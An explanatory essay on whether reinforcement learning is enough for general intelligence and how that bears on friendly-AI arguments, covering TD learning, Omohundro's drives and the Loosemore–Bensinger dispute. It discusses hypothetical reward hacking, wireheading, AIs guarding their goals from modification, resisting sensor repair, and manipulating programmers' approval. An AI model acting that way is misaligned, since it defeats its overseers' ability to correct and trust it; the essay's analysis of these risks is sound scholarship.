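# Is reinforcement learning enough for general intelligence? How models of intelligence shape the dispute over friendly AI

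## What reinforcement learning is, and four questions about whether it is enough

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act. The program tries actions, receives a score for how well it is doing, and changes its behaviour to make its total score over time as high as possible. Researchers have used RL to build programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, and AI companies now also use it to train language models that have already learned from large amounts of human text.

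Some researchers hold that a reinforcement learner in a rich enough world could acquire every ability that people call intelligence. Others hold that learning from reward is at most one part of a mind, and that intelligence depends more on other ingredients, such as built-in structure or knowledge taken from human writing. The disagreement matters outside the field because many arguments about dangerous AI are based on a machine driven by reward. If that is a poor model of how intelligence comes about, some of those arguments need to be revised and others may fail.

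### The parts of a reinforcement learner

In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide every reinforcement learning problem into an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A robot in a maze might get −1 for every step before it escapes. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule based on experience.

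Reward indicates how well the agent did but not what it should have done. Losing another point, for example, doesn't show the robot where the way out is. This separates RL from supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the correct answer for each training example.

Because rewards may come late, the designer has to decide how much a later reward counts. The usual device is a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's task is to make the following sum as large as possible on average:

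G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the sum. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards. The value of a state, written V(s), is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy.

Delay also creates the problem that Marvin Minsky, in 1961, called credit assignment, which is working out which decisions in a long series deserve credit for its success. In the same year, Donald Michie described an early answer, a noughts-and-crosses learner called MENACE that was made of matchboxes. Each box stood for a position in the game, and the coloured beads inside it stood for the possible moves. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random, and after the game added beads to the boxes used or removed them,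 depending on the result. A bad move in a won game therefore got credit along with the good ones, and only many further games could correct the mistake.

### A corridor with three steps

Another answer is to let the values themselves carry the credit. Take a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with an exit after C. The agent always walks forward. Leaving through the exit earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and each walk starts again at A. After every step from a state s to the next state s′, with reward r, the agent applies the simplest rule in the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* of Sutton and Barto's book:

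V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket is the difference between two estimates of the value of s. One is the old V(s), and the other is r + γV(s′), which the agent can form one step later, when it has a little more information. The step size α sets how much of the difference the agent corrects at once. In this example, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, all values start at 0, and the exit's value stays at 0.

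On the first walk, V(A) and V(B) stay at 0 because the reward and the next cell's value are both 0. At C the bracket is 1 + 0 − 0, so V(C) rises to 0.5. On the second walk, B leads to C, which now has a value of 0.5, so V(B) becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. The agent had already passed A by then, so V(A) doesn't change until the third walk.

| After walk | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
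| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| in the limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value spreads backwards from the exit, one cell per walk, so A ends up with a high value even though the agent gets no reward there. If A also had a side door into a dead end, an agent that compared the values of the cells ahead would have a reason to go to B.

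### The problem and the methods

The pace of one cell per walk comes from the update rule. The same chapter also describes a Monte Carlo method, which waits until the walk is over and then moves each value towards the discounted reward that followed. With the same α and γ, this method gives A, B and C the values 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 after a single walk, whereas the one-step rule needs five walks to bring A to 0.405. On other tasks the one-step rule has the advantage. For example, a commuter who moves to a new office but joins the same motorway can reuse what she knows about the motorway before she has finished her first drive home from there.

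The RL problem is to obtain as much reward as possible over time, and RL methods are particular ways of trying to solve it. Sutton and Barto count any method well suited to solving the problem as an RL method. They therefore include dynamic programming, a family of techniques from control engineering that usually requires complete knowledge of the environment in advance. The boundary is not perfectly clear, though. Genetic algorithms, which breed and select whole candidate solutions, can also find policies that earn a lot of reward, but Sutton and Barto do not count them as RL systems by themselves.

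"RL is enough for intelligence" may be a claim about the RL problem, that any agent which solved it in a rich world would be intelligent, however it did so. It could also be a claim about methods, that the known trial-and-error algorithms would produce intelligence if run at sufficient scale. The claim about the problem is much easier to defend, but it gives an engineer much less guidance. A critic who shows that a particular algorithm cannot plan weakens only the claim about methods.

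### What people mean by general intelligence

How much remains to be proved also depends on the definition of intelligence. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter added breadth, which is what "general" usually means. *A Simple Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes their informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Minsky compared machines with people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that AI makes machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". Many researchers instead use a list of abilities, such as perceiving, remembering, planning and communicating.

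Anyone who defines intelligence by goals is almost committed to the view that RL is enough before looking at any evidence. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain that if we combine McCarthy's definition with Sutton's hypothesis that all goals amount to maximising reward, then solving RL is sufficient for building AI. Someone who has in mind Minsky's comparison or a list of abilities can still ask whether a reward maximiser would ever hold a conversation or prove a theorem. Two people can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether RL is enough, because they define intelligence differently.

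### Friendliness, and why reward comes into it

Friendliness is the older term for what most people now call alignment, which means that an advanced AI reliably acts for human good. Arguments that an advanced AI might be unfriendly often start from an idealised agent called a utility maximiser, which assigns every outcome a number and always takes the action with the highest expected number. Suppose the number is how many paperclips exist. A capable agent would try to keep itself working and acquire resources, because it would predict more paperclips if it did. Survival and resources are instrumental goals, which the agent pursues because they help it achieve its final goal, without anyone having to program them in.

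Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, generalized this claim, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will tend to improve themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency, and that they will come to represent their goals as utility functions. He also argues that they will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and that almost all of them will guard their utility functions from modification and their measuring equipment from corruption. The reasoning is fairly secure for an agent that ranks all outcomes and chooses the best. Whether the AI that people build will resemble such an agent is a separate question, and Omohundro assumes a lot when he writes "of any design".

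RL seems to supply the resemblance. An RL agent tries to maximise a number over long stretches of time, and with γ near 1 it takes distant consequences into account. *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis (Ding, 2026), describes the field's central idea as specifying what the agent should want and leaving open how it should behave. That is a fair description of what makes RL useful, and it is also where people who worry about unfriendly AI expect trouble. Sutton and Barto share some of this worry. They recall Norbert Wiener's warning, illustrated by the story of the monkey's paw, about devices that grant what one asked for and ignore what one meant.

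The two kinds of agent are not entirely alike, however. The paperclip maximiser's number refers to paperclips, whereas reward is a signal that the agent receives. Sutton and Barto place the machinery that computes this signal in the environment, where the agent may be able to act on it. The agent can therefore get the signal without achieving what the designer wanted it to stand for.

When an agent obtains reward in a way the designer did not intend, researchers call this reward hacking. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and learns to take them even when doing so loses the game. They add that anyone who has worked with RL has probably seen systems find unexpected ways to obtain reward, some of them welcome. In the corridor example, if reaching the exit did not end the walk, the agent might learn to step back and forth across the threshold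 and collect 1 each time.

Wireheading is the extreme case, in which the agent takes control of its reward signal. The corridor agent would find the counter that records its reward, set it as high as possible, and then have no reason to keep walking. Omohundro's maximiser would instead protect the counter from tampering. Anyone who applies conclusions about a "utility maximiser" to a "reward-driven AI" can therefore predict the wrong behaviour.

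### Four questions that often run together

Claims that RL is enough, and fears about what a reward-driven AI would do, draw on answers to four different questions:

1. Can reward express any goal?
2. Would maximising reward in a rich world call forth every ability?
3. Can an agent learn all this with feasible data and computing power?
4. Does an agent trained by reward come to want reward?

Whether reward can express any goal is a question about goals, not about learning. Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals that are the agent's own from goals that belong to a designer. A designer also faces a practical difficulty, because a suitable reward may exist but be hard to find. Sutton and Barto report that practitioners often search by informal trial and error, adjusting the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. They also describe experiments in which an agent with limited computing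 power or time came closer to the designer's goal when it was rewarded for something other than that goal. Something similar seems to have happened in the evolution of taste. People cannot directly assess the nutritional value of most of what they eat, so they inherited a liking for certain tastes, which served their ancestors well but serves them less well now that sweets are easy to get.

Even if the reward is right, maximising it in the corridor requires only walking forward, so the answer to the question about abilities depends on how much the environment requires. A lecture called *Reward is Enough*, based on a 2021 paper of the same name, uses the example of a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other squirrels about the hiding places. The lecture concedes that most environments in RL research are nowhere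 near rich enough to require such abilities, and points to the natural world as one that is. But the squirrel argument concerns what a successful policy would have to contain and leaves open how a learner might find one.

Finding it may be hopeless in practice. If each cell of the corridor has ten doors, one leading onward and nine ending the walk, a learner that chooses at random will reach the reward about once in a thousand walks with three cells, and about once in 10²⁰ with twenty. Until it first reaches the reward, it has nothing to learn from. Sutton and Barto discuss this as the problem of sparse reward. One remedy is to begin with an easier task and make it harder as the agent improves; another is to learn from an expert's behaviour. Ding describes a more recent remedy: starting from models that already encode broad knowledge of the world, so that the agent explores more sensibly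 and needs less experience. This makes evidence about feasibility ambiguous, because when a pretrained system becomes good at something after only a modest amount of reward training, one observer credits the reward and another credits the pretraining.

The question about wanting is easy to overlook because textbooks describe the agent's goal as maximising reward. During training, an update rule uses reward to change some numbers. The corridor agent's table holds predictions of reward, and if the agent chose its steps by consulting them, one could fairly describe it as seeking reward. Other RL methods adjust the policy directly and may leave only a tendency to walk forward. A trained agent might seek the reward, seek the exit, or have no aim beyond the next step, and in each case it would behave the same way in the corridor. The differences appear when somebody moves the reward away from the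 exit or puts the counter within reach.

Sutton's view of goals fits this rather well. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a note on Sutton's essay about the definition of intelligence, Sutton holds that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand the system as having one. By that standard, an agent wants reward if assuming that it does predicts its behavior in the altered corridor better than the alternatives do.

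A person can answer these questions in almost any combination, for example by accepting the squirrel argument but thinking that no one could ever afford the training. The fears do not all depend on the same answers either. Wireheading as a deliberate aim requires an agent that wants reward, whereas Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources would apply equally to an agent that was trained by reward and ended up wanting something else.

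## The Loosemore dispute: are the dangerous AIs of the thought experiments impossible?

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist at Wells College, thinks that the dangerous AIs in the best-known thought experiments could never exist. In 2014 he argued that an AI that did monstrous things in the name of human happiness would be too incoherent to become intelligent, let alone unstoppable. In 2016 he added that people who defend such scenarios rely on an AI controlled by reinforcement learning (RL), and that RL can't control anything much cleverer than an insect. Most of the replies appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people worked out many of the early arguments about AI risk, and both sides were short-tempered.

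### The nanny with the dopamine drip

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacks three scenarios. In the first, from Omohundro, a machine protects itself and acquires resources. In the second, from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a computer ordered to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In the third, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a neural network learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and, once it is powerful enough, fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

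The nanny with the drip is the clearest case. Loosemore's argument against it, including a final step that he spells out in a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, goes roughly as follows:

1. The nanny is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. Anything that intelligent knows that its own reasoning is fallible. Its concepts are vague at the edges, its probabilities can be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short when resources run out.
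3. Everyone, including the programmers, tells the nanny that the drip is not what they wanted. This is strong evidence that the plan results from an error.
4. The nanny goes ahead anyway, so it must treat its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
5. The nanny therefore knows that it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible, which is a contradiction.
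6. A machine that ignored this contradiction would have ignored others throughout its development, so it would never have become superintelligent.

The problem is in step 3, where "error" can mean either a reasoner's false belief, such as that a lethal drip is harmless, or a programmer's mistake in writing down a goal he didn't intend. The nanny may have no false beliefs. It can correctly predict that the drip maximises whatever its code counts as pleasure and that people will hate the drip, and it can know that its programmers made a mistake. These beliefs don't contradict one another. Knowing that it is fallible gives the nanny a reason to check whether the drip produces the most pleasure, but no reason to pursue something other than pleasure.

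Loosemore openly treats the two kinds of error as one. In his imagined conversation, the programmers remind the nanny that its reasoning engine can reach conclusions that conflict with the evidence, then give their own design error as "a perfect example."

A commenter on the longer version made the same objection. Suppose the programmers tell the AI to maximise benevolence, which the code defines as some predicate B001. The AI may notice that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence, but as a B001 maximiser it would have no reason to change. Loosemore answered that he had used "benevolence" in the ordinary human sense, and that the commenter was repeating a view the paper had demolished. Another commenter then accused him of equivocation. If the word means B001, the AI can consistently believe that a forced drip is benevolent, but if it means actual benevolence, nothing in the scenario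 implies that the AI believes this. The objection seems correct to methodical readers of the scenario, though the same commenter admitted that MIRI had invited the confusion by describing a happiness maximiser as having benevolent motives.

### Knowing what people mean, and caring about it

Rob Bensinger gave the fullest reply in "The genie knows, but doesn't care", posted on LessWrong on 6 September 2013, before the symposium paper came out. He was answering an earlier statement of the argument, in which Loosemore said that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also be too confused to avoid frying its own circuits, and would never become powerful.

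Bensinger agrees that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, but denies that understanding this would motivate it to do what they meant. An AI's picture of the world can contain a complete and accurate account of human values while its utility function refers to something else, just as a con man can understand his victim's wishes very well without wanting to fulfil them.

Bensinger argues that programmers can't simply tell an AI to do what people mean, because they would have to write that instruction into the first, weak version of the AI, which can't yet work out what the instruction means. By the time the AI is clever enough to see what its programmers should have written, it is already acting on what they did write. *Ghosts in the Machine*, an earlier essay that Bensinger's post follows up, makes the point more simply with a computer chip, which will do nothing if someone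 tells it to do whatever it wants, because nobody has programmed it to understand the instruction. Bensinger adds that finding code that made an AI reliably care about its programmers' true intentions would mean solving the problem of friendliness, so it can't be a way to avoid the problem.

An AI can therefore be intelligent without being friendly, so the contradiction Loosemore claimed to find disappears. It is still unclear how likely such an AI is. Bensinger imagines that programmers write the AI's goal in advance and that the AI acquires its knowledge later and separately. If an AI instead learned its goals and its knowledge from the same material, its understanding of what people mean might shape what it tried to do, although nothing guarantees this. Today's language models understand ordinary requests and mostly carry them out, which has revived the question but not settled it.

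Loosemore has a better point about what he calls checking code, a part of the program that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI whose goal was to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check before acting wouldn't check before the rewiring.

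The two men have different designs in mind. Yudkowsky is right if the AI is built to maximise satisfaction, since rewiring is an excellent way to increase it, while Loosemore is right if the AI must get approval for every plan, since that includes the rewiring plan. But the approval rule only works if the programmers can say what counts as a plan and what counts as approval. An AI might never break the rule as written, yet still get people to approve things they didn't understand by describing its plans in a slanted way. Loosemore's reply to Yudkowsky shows that one failure is avoidable, but it doesn't support his repeated claim that the remaining work is trivial.

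### Many weak constraints

Loosemore says other people find the nanny believable because they assume that every future AI will be a "Canonical Logical AI", which stores explicit statements about the world, reasons from them by logical rules and picks the action with the highest expected utility. He prefers a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Its motives would work the same way as its thinking, so there would be no single statement of the goal for a programmer to get wrong.

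His positive argument is then fairly short:

1. In such a mind, thousands of constraints bear on every decision.
2. Drugging people against their will satisfies a few of these constraints and violates nearly all the rest.
3. The mind therefore settles on some other plan.
4. The only general intelligences that exist, about seven billion human beings at the time, are of this type, whereas nobody has ever built a general intelligence of the logical type.

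Suppose the system weighs a thousand constraints equally, such as that people stay healthy, see their friends and don't protest. If the drip satisfies ten of them, almost any other plan beats it, and it hardly matters if a programmer gets one constraint wrong. This is a real advantage over a single formula for happiness. We can still write down a number for each plan:

H = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

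Here cᵢ is 1 if the plan satisfies constraint i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that constraint. In the simplest networks of this kind, where any two elements influence each other equally and elements change one at a time, each change either raises a total like H or leaves it unchanged. As Loosemore points out, no part of the network has to calculate H, but the network still moves towards a high value of it. The system is safe because its constraints concern the right things. If they all came from the same faulty source, such as records of how pleased people looked, having a thousand of them would help very little.

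The existence of seven billion people is weaker evidence than it seems. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that human brains share a common origin and so amount to one example of evolved intelligence. People also do terrible things to others against the victims' will, sometimes while clearly understanding the objections. Human beings are also not a working model of the AI that Loosemore recommends. In the version of the paper on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) website, he concedes that nobody has built a swarm relaxation AGI and that there is little or no research on using the idea for a whole mind.

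Loosemore ends the 2014 paper by predicting that even a badly designed logical AI would notice its own contradiction and convert itself to swarm relaxation. This prediction depends on the same ambiguity about error. An AI that discovers a weakness in its reasoning has a reason to improve that reasoning, but Omohundro's argument about self-protection suggests that it would try to keep its goal intact as it did so.

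### The case against global RL

By 2016 Loosemore had a different target. Loosemore (2016), in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, begins with a warning that he is talking only about RL that controls a whole system, or global RL. He accepts that small circuits inside a mind may use something like it, and in the comments he says he believes they do in people. The argument of the essay has six steps:

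1. Most danger scenarios have an easy remedy, which is a top-level goal that limits how far the AI's instrumental goals may override its other goals.
2. When Loosemore proposes this remedy, defenders of the scenarios answer that the AI developed its intelligence through RL, so no programmer was there to write such a goal.
3. RL works only where the reward is clear and the possible policies are short and few. Neither is true of a whole intelligent life.
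4. Where RL seems to manage something harder, other machinery does the real work.
5. The resources that RL needs explode exponentially as the task gets harder.
6. A superintelligence under the control of RL is therefore a fiction, and donors who pay for research on making it safe are wasting their money.

The first commenter objected to step 1, asking how anyone would program a limit on power. In chess, would using the queen or taking a piece be too powerful? A programmer needs a definition that the machine can apply, and Loosemore's essay doesn't give one.

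For step 3 he relies mainly on psychology, which he says had abandoned RL as an explanation of thought by the 1960s, after three decades of failure. A later section covers that history. He gives the example of a student in a library with an equation that requires L'Hôpital's rule, from calculus. The student could also jump on the table and sing, or drive home for a marmite sandwich. He asks whether she picked the rule because she once happened to try it on this exact equation and got a pleasant hit of dopamine. He also asks how a good job could reinforce the decision to go to college, when the two are years apart.

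These examples count against a learner that keeps a separate strength for each action in each exact situation, as Michie's matchboxes did, but much less against RL in general. Even the corridor learner of the first section passes credit back to steps that earned no reward themselves, and a learner that recognises similarities between situations could carry a habit such as "look for a rule that fits" from old equations to new ones. The student example therefore shows that one very simple method is hopeless for mathematics, but ruling out other RL methods would take a further argument.

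Loosemore also points to what RL had achieved. The 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition asked programs to drive an underpowered car up a hill, play Tetris, hover a simulated helicopter and keep a ball away from opposing robots. He considers helicopter hovering an insect-level task, and compares DeepMind's program for playing Atari games to an amoeba. This was a harsh but not absurd description of the state of the art. Its strength as evidence about what RL could ever do depends on his reason for expecting no further progress, which is the explosion in step 5.

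### The ladder as a prediction

Loosemore illustrates the explosion with a ladder of tasks:

| Task for RL | What Loosemore says it needs |
|---|---|
| Balance a stick on its end | An Arduino, which is a small hobbyist's circuit board |
| Control a model helicopter | A PC |
| Play Go or Atari games | Google Brain, with tens of thousands of processor cores |
| Control an artificial rat that gets by in the real world | More than all the processing power on the planet |
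| Cook a meal | All the computing power in the local galactic cluster |
| Be as smart as Winnie the Pooh | Every molecule in the universe, converted into a computer |

He is joking about the bear, but he means the exponential growth seriously, which makes the ladder unusually easy to test. A robot that learned to cook by RL on one company's computers would refute it by a huge margin.

The first three rows of the table describe what RL systems had already done, and the last three are extrapolation. Loosemore doesn't say what the requirements are exponential in, and he offers no measurements. He could have in mind a real problem, sparse reward, as in the corridor with ten doors per cell. But if the learner there also gets a small reward for each correct door, it can learn the cells one at a time, at about ten tries each, and twenty cells take about two hundred walks instead of 10²⁰. The exponential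 growth comes from blind search with rare feedback, and a better search method or more informative feedback removes it.

A commenter made a similar argument. RL itself is a simple loop, in which the system predicts which action will lead to the most reward and takes it. The commenter conceded that the prediction methods then in use might well require exponentially growing resources, but said we couldn't infer much from this about future methods. The commenter also mentioned AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which uses machine learning to discard most possible moves almost immediately.

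AlphaGo exposes an inconsistency in the ladder. Loosemore says that the Atari player already combined RL with other mechanisms. The third rung therefore shows the computing power needed by RL with additional machinery, whereas the figures for the harder tasks assume RL without it. The exponential growth has no support if the machinery is allowed for every task, and if it is allowed for none, the third rung should have been out of reach too. RL systems have since learned much harder things on computers that companies own, usually with help from search, simulated practice or pretraining. The ladder is wrong about RL in the broad sense, and Loosemore can keep it only by restricting it to a kind of RL that hardly anyone proposes to scale up.

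### If other machinery does the work, does the reward still matter?

Kaj Sotala raised this problem of definition in the comments. He quoted Sutton and Barto, who count any method well suited to solving the RL problem as an RL method, and concluded that an RL system does not have to try things at random without understanding them.

Loosemore replied that he had already dealt with this under the name "extra machinery." Machinery clever enough to cope with real situations, he said, has thousands of components working together, and it would be perverse to make the final choice among their plans by a single number, which would waste the machinery's intelligence. He added that, in practice, the other parts of RL systems had become sophisticated only where they took over completely and the researcher gave up on the reward signal.

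Sotala used "RL" to mean a problem, while Loosemore used it to mean a mechanism. Take a system that models the world, imagines several plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. Sotala would call the whole system RL, while Loosemore would say that RL now played only a token part in it. They could agree about every component of the system and still disagree about whether RL had succeeded. Loosemore told Sotala, "You did not read the essay carefully enough," but Sotala had noticed that the essay's argument against RL applied to only one way of doing it.

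Loosemore measures the importance of reward by how much it contributes to a system's abilities, and he is probably right that it often contributes little. But a component that contributes little can still determine the system's goal. If we train a chess program in the usual way but give it +1 for losing, the same search and the same kind of network will produce a player that tries to get itself checkmated. Reward is then, in Loosemore's phrase, "one parameter among thousands", and changing it reverses the program's behaviour. For friendliness, this effect on the goal matters more than how much reward contributes to the system's abilities. The example may not apply to systems that have other sources of motivation, such as habits learned from human text before any training with reward.

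One commenter proposed as a compromise that RL is "necessary but not sufficient" for adaptive intelligent behaviour. On this view, a huge amount of unsupervised learning (learning to describe and predict the stream of experience without any reward) builds a rich set of abstractions, and a crude, error-prone RL algorithm uses them to decide what to do. The commenter argued from introspection, claiming to be "amazing at perception" and terrible at planning. This is weak evidence, since people might plan badly simply because planning is hard. However, the design resembles how companies later built language models, training them first on prediction and then with rewards.

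Loosemore objected that the commenter had offered no proof that RL was necessary. This was fair, but his own essay doesn't prove that RL is unnecessary. Psychologists may have been right to reject RL as a complete theory of the mind even if every mind needs some of it. Another commenter, Viliam, thought that Loosemore was overselling his point, replacing the behaviourists' mistake of saying that human cognition was RL with the opposite mistake of saying that RL was irrelevant to it. Viliam suggested that reward might, for example, narrow down the endless options that a person could consider.

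Loosemore's answer to Viliam is more moderate than the essay. He says nobody denies that intelligent systems notice rewards and use them to guide behaviour, but the danger scenarios require something much more specific. This gives up the claim that RL has become irrelevant to explaining human thought, but keeps the claim that RL isn't in overall control. Whether the compromise design counts as global RL then depends on what "control" means, because reward doesn't produce most of that system's abilities but ultimately determines what the system does.

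### Who assumes global RL?

The commenter gjm wanted evidence that anyone held the view Loosemore was attacking. Loosemore had quoted one example, a post by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, about an RL system that tampers with its own reward sensor. But Karnofsky offered this as one challenge among several. gjm then looked at MIRI's mission statement and technical agenda, followed the index entries for "reinforcement learning" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and searched LessWrong. Some of these texts treated RL as one possible part of an AI, but none assumed that a superintelligence would come from RL alone.

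Loosemore answered, "Pick any one you like." He was referring to what people said when he pressed them, and he later added a passage to the essay to make this clear. He named Daniel Dewey, with whom he had argued in person at Stanford. Another commenter remarked that he seemed to have had two conversations, which is a bit unkind, because Loosemore says he met the same retreat to RL many times. But readers can check gjm's sources and not Loosemore's conversations, and his memory of arguments he believes he won isn't enough to support a claim about what "all" the popular scenarios assume.

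RL does appear in some written arguments, and at least one author puts it at the centre. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on gwern.net, warns of the harm that superintelligent agents could do if people train them by RL, and claims that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. But since he counts every problem as an RL problem, he can hardly mean the rat-and-lever mechanism that Loosemore says can't scale.

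RL entered the discussion differently in an older exchange. In a mailing-list message, Bill Hibbard (2006) defended his proposals for safe AI against Yudkowsky's criticism. Yudkowsky said it was fair to cite a problem general to supervised learning and reinforcement, because Hibbard was proposing to use exactly those. He complained that one can always appeal to some "different algorithm" that is somehow free of the problem. Hibbard denied that Yudkowsky had demonstrated a general problem. Here Hibbard, who was disputing the danger, brought in reinforcement, and Yudkowsky, who was warning of it, was responding to him. This case doesn't fit Loosemore's story, in which defenders of the scenarios resort to RL when they run out of other answers.

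### Does the danger depend on the design?

Several commenters thought it made no difference who assumed what, because the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on architecture. The most careful of them divided programs into those that never initiate action, those that only react by fixed reflexes, and those that have preferences and try to satisfy them by changing the world. For the last group, the commenter said, it hardly matters how the preferences work. A utility maximiser might write ever larger numbers into the memory location that holds its utility. A system that decides by a vote among sub-agents might keep creating voters who are happy with the plan of creating voters. RL agents were a convenient illustration, and five years earlier people had mostly talked about utility maximisers.

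Loosemore was more receptive to this than to anything else in the thread. He said that if everyone described the task as finding designs that avoid such traps, they would all be working toward the same goal. He still couldn't see how research on RL agents would help, because he thought nothing could carry over from a mechanism that can't scale. The other side answered that universal Turing machines, with their unlimited memory, and perfectly efficient Carnot engines are worth studying even though nobody can build them. Loosemore replied that studying some abstractions teaches nothing. His example was an invented "Quring Machine", which computes by sending its input tape to a lifeless planet and waiting for life to evolve there and build a suitable computer.

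He is right that being an abstraction isn't enough. A result about an idealised machine applies to real machines if it depends only on features they share with it. The Carnot limit applies to car engines because they also turn heat into work. By this standard, Omohundro's argument about self-protection should apply to more designs than results about wireheading, which apply only to agents whose goal is reward.

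The commenter's general claim is that for any architecture, one can exhibit some system that falls into a trap of this kind. That would be true even if such systems were extremely rare, so it doesn't show that an ordinary, competently built AI is likely to fall into one. Showing that requires looking at how people will actually build the AI, including what architecture they use.

### Crude or flexible

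A commenter suggested that people who talk about RL in the far future use the term loosely, to mean a system that takes actions one after another and receives reward, with few of the other details of today's algorithms. Loosemore replied that neither a crude nor a flexible version of RL would lead to a dangerous superintelligence. An AI that used crude RL might well do something bizarre, such as rewiring its sensors to get more reward, but crude RL can't scale up to superintelligence. An AI that took account of rewards in a flexible and subtle way might scale, but then it would be "almost trivial" to build in checks and balances that keep it from doing anything so idiotic.

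We can grant the first half for a learner that works like the rat and its lever. The second half doesn't follow, because "flexible" again covers two properties. A system is flexible about means if it models the world in detail, plans over years and changes its plans when they fail. It is flexible about ends if many different considerations bear on what it is trying to bring about. A system needs flexibility about means to be highly capable, but flexibility about ends is what would make it safe, and then only if the considerations are good ones. Karnofsky's imagined system is very flexible about means but pursues only a single number. It understands its own reward sensor, foresees that people will try to repair the sensor and plans to prevent them.

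Loosemore gives the example of a teenager who doesn't want to take out the trash, so he redefines "trash" as whatever is in his bedroom wastebasket, empties that, and announces that he has finished. Loosemore says that anyone with sense eventually realises he will end up "screwed" if he goes on like this, so he stops. Presumably he would be screwed because his parents would catch him, or because the kitchen would start to smell and he has to live there. He stops because redefining the word has consequences he dislikes. A machine that nobody can punish, and whose only goal is the TASK-COMPLETED signal, would have neither reason to stop, and its intelligence would help it keep the signal coming.

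Another commenter offered William Powers's psychological theory as a counterexample. It describes people as layered systems of feedback control, in which each layer sets targets for the one below. The commenter argued that such a system could be arbitrarily complex and still be open to self-modification and hijacked rewards. Loosemore dismissed the example because, he said, cognitive psychologists regard Powers's theory as a relic. That may be so, but a theory that fails to describe people could still describe a machine that someone could build.

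For his dilemma to hold, Loosemore needs to show that flexibility about means brings flexibility about ends. He comes closest in his reply to Sotala, where he argues that letting a single number make the final decision would waste everything the clever machinery had achieved, and that nobody he knew of had got such a system to work. AlphaGo is some evidence against him, since it combined learned judgement with deep search and its only goal was to win. The evidence is limited because winning is all that matters in Go, and a single number may work much worse in a world where many things matter at once.

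The two sides picture a mind differently. Loosemore thinks of intelligence as an enormous number of interacting constraints, in which understanding and motivation use the same machinery. He thinks a being that understood everything people object to about the drip, and was unmoved by any of it, would be broken in a way that must show up elsewhere. Bensinger and most of the commenters think of a capable planner whose goal can be replaced without making it less intelligent. People with the first picture find the nanny absurd, while people with the second find it an obvious possibility. In 2016 there was no working general AI to support either picture, and the dispute about crude and flexible RL could not make up for that.

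## Animals and people: behaviourism, its critics and dopamine

People are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, so it makes sense to ask how much they learn by reward. In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Loosemore calls RL irrelevant to explaining human thought. Many psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century believed almost the opposite. By the time Loosemore wrote, many neuroscientists thought that the brain uses something very like the update rule from the corridor example.

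### From the puzzle box to the Skinner box

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and put food outside. A cat could open the door by pulling a loop of wire, for example. At first it clawed at everything until it caught the loop by accident. Over later trials its escape times fell only gradually, which suggested to Thorndike that it never understood the mechanism. His law of effect, in its 1911 form, states that a response becomes more firmly connected to a situation when satisfaction follows it, and less firmly when discomfort follows. Michie's matchbox machine works almost exactly this way, with beads in place of connections.

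Behaviourists wanted a science of behaviour that didn't rely on reports of inner experience. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), stimulus-response theorists often compared the animal to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Clark Hull, one of the most ambitious, hoped to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial. Theorists in this tradition assumed that what they learned from very simple mazes would later explain behaviour in its full complexity, according to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024).

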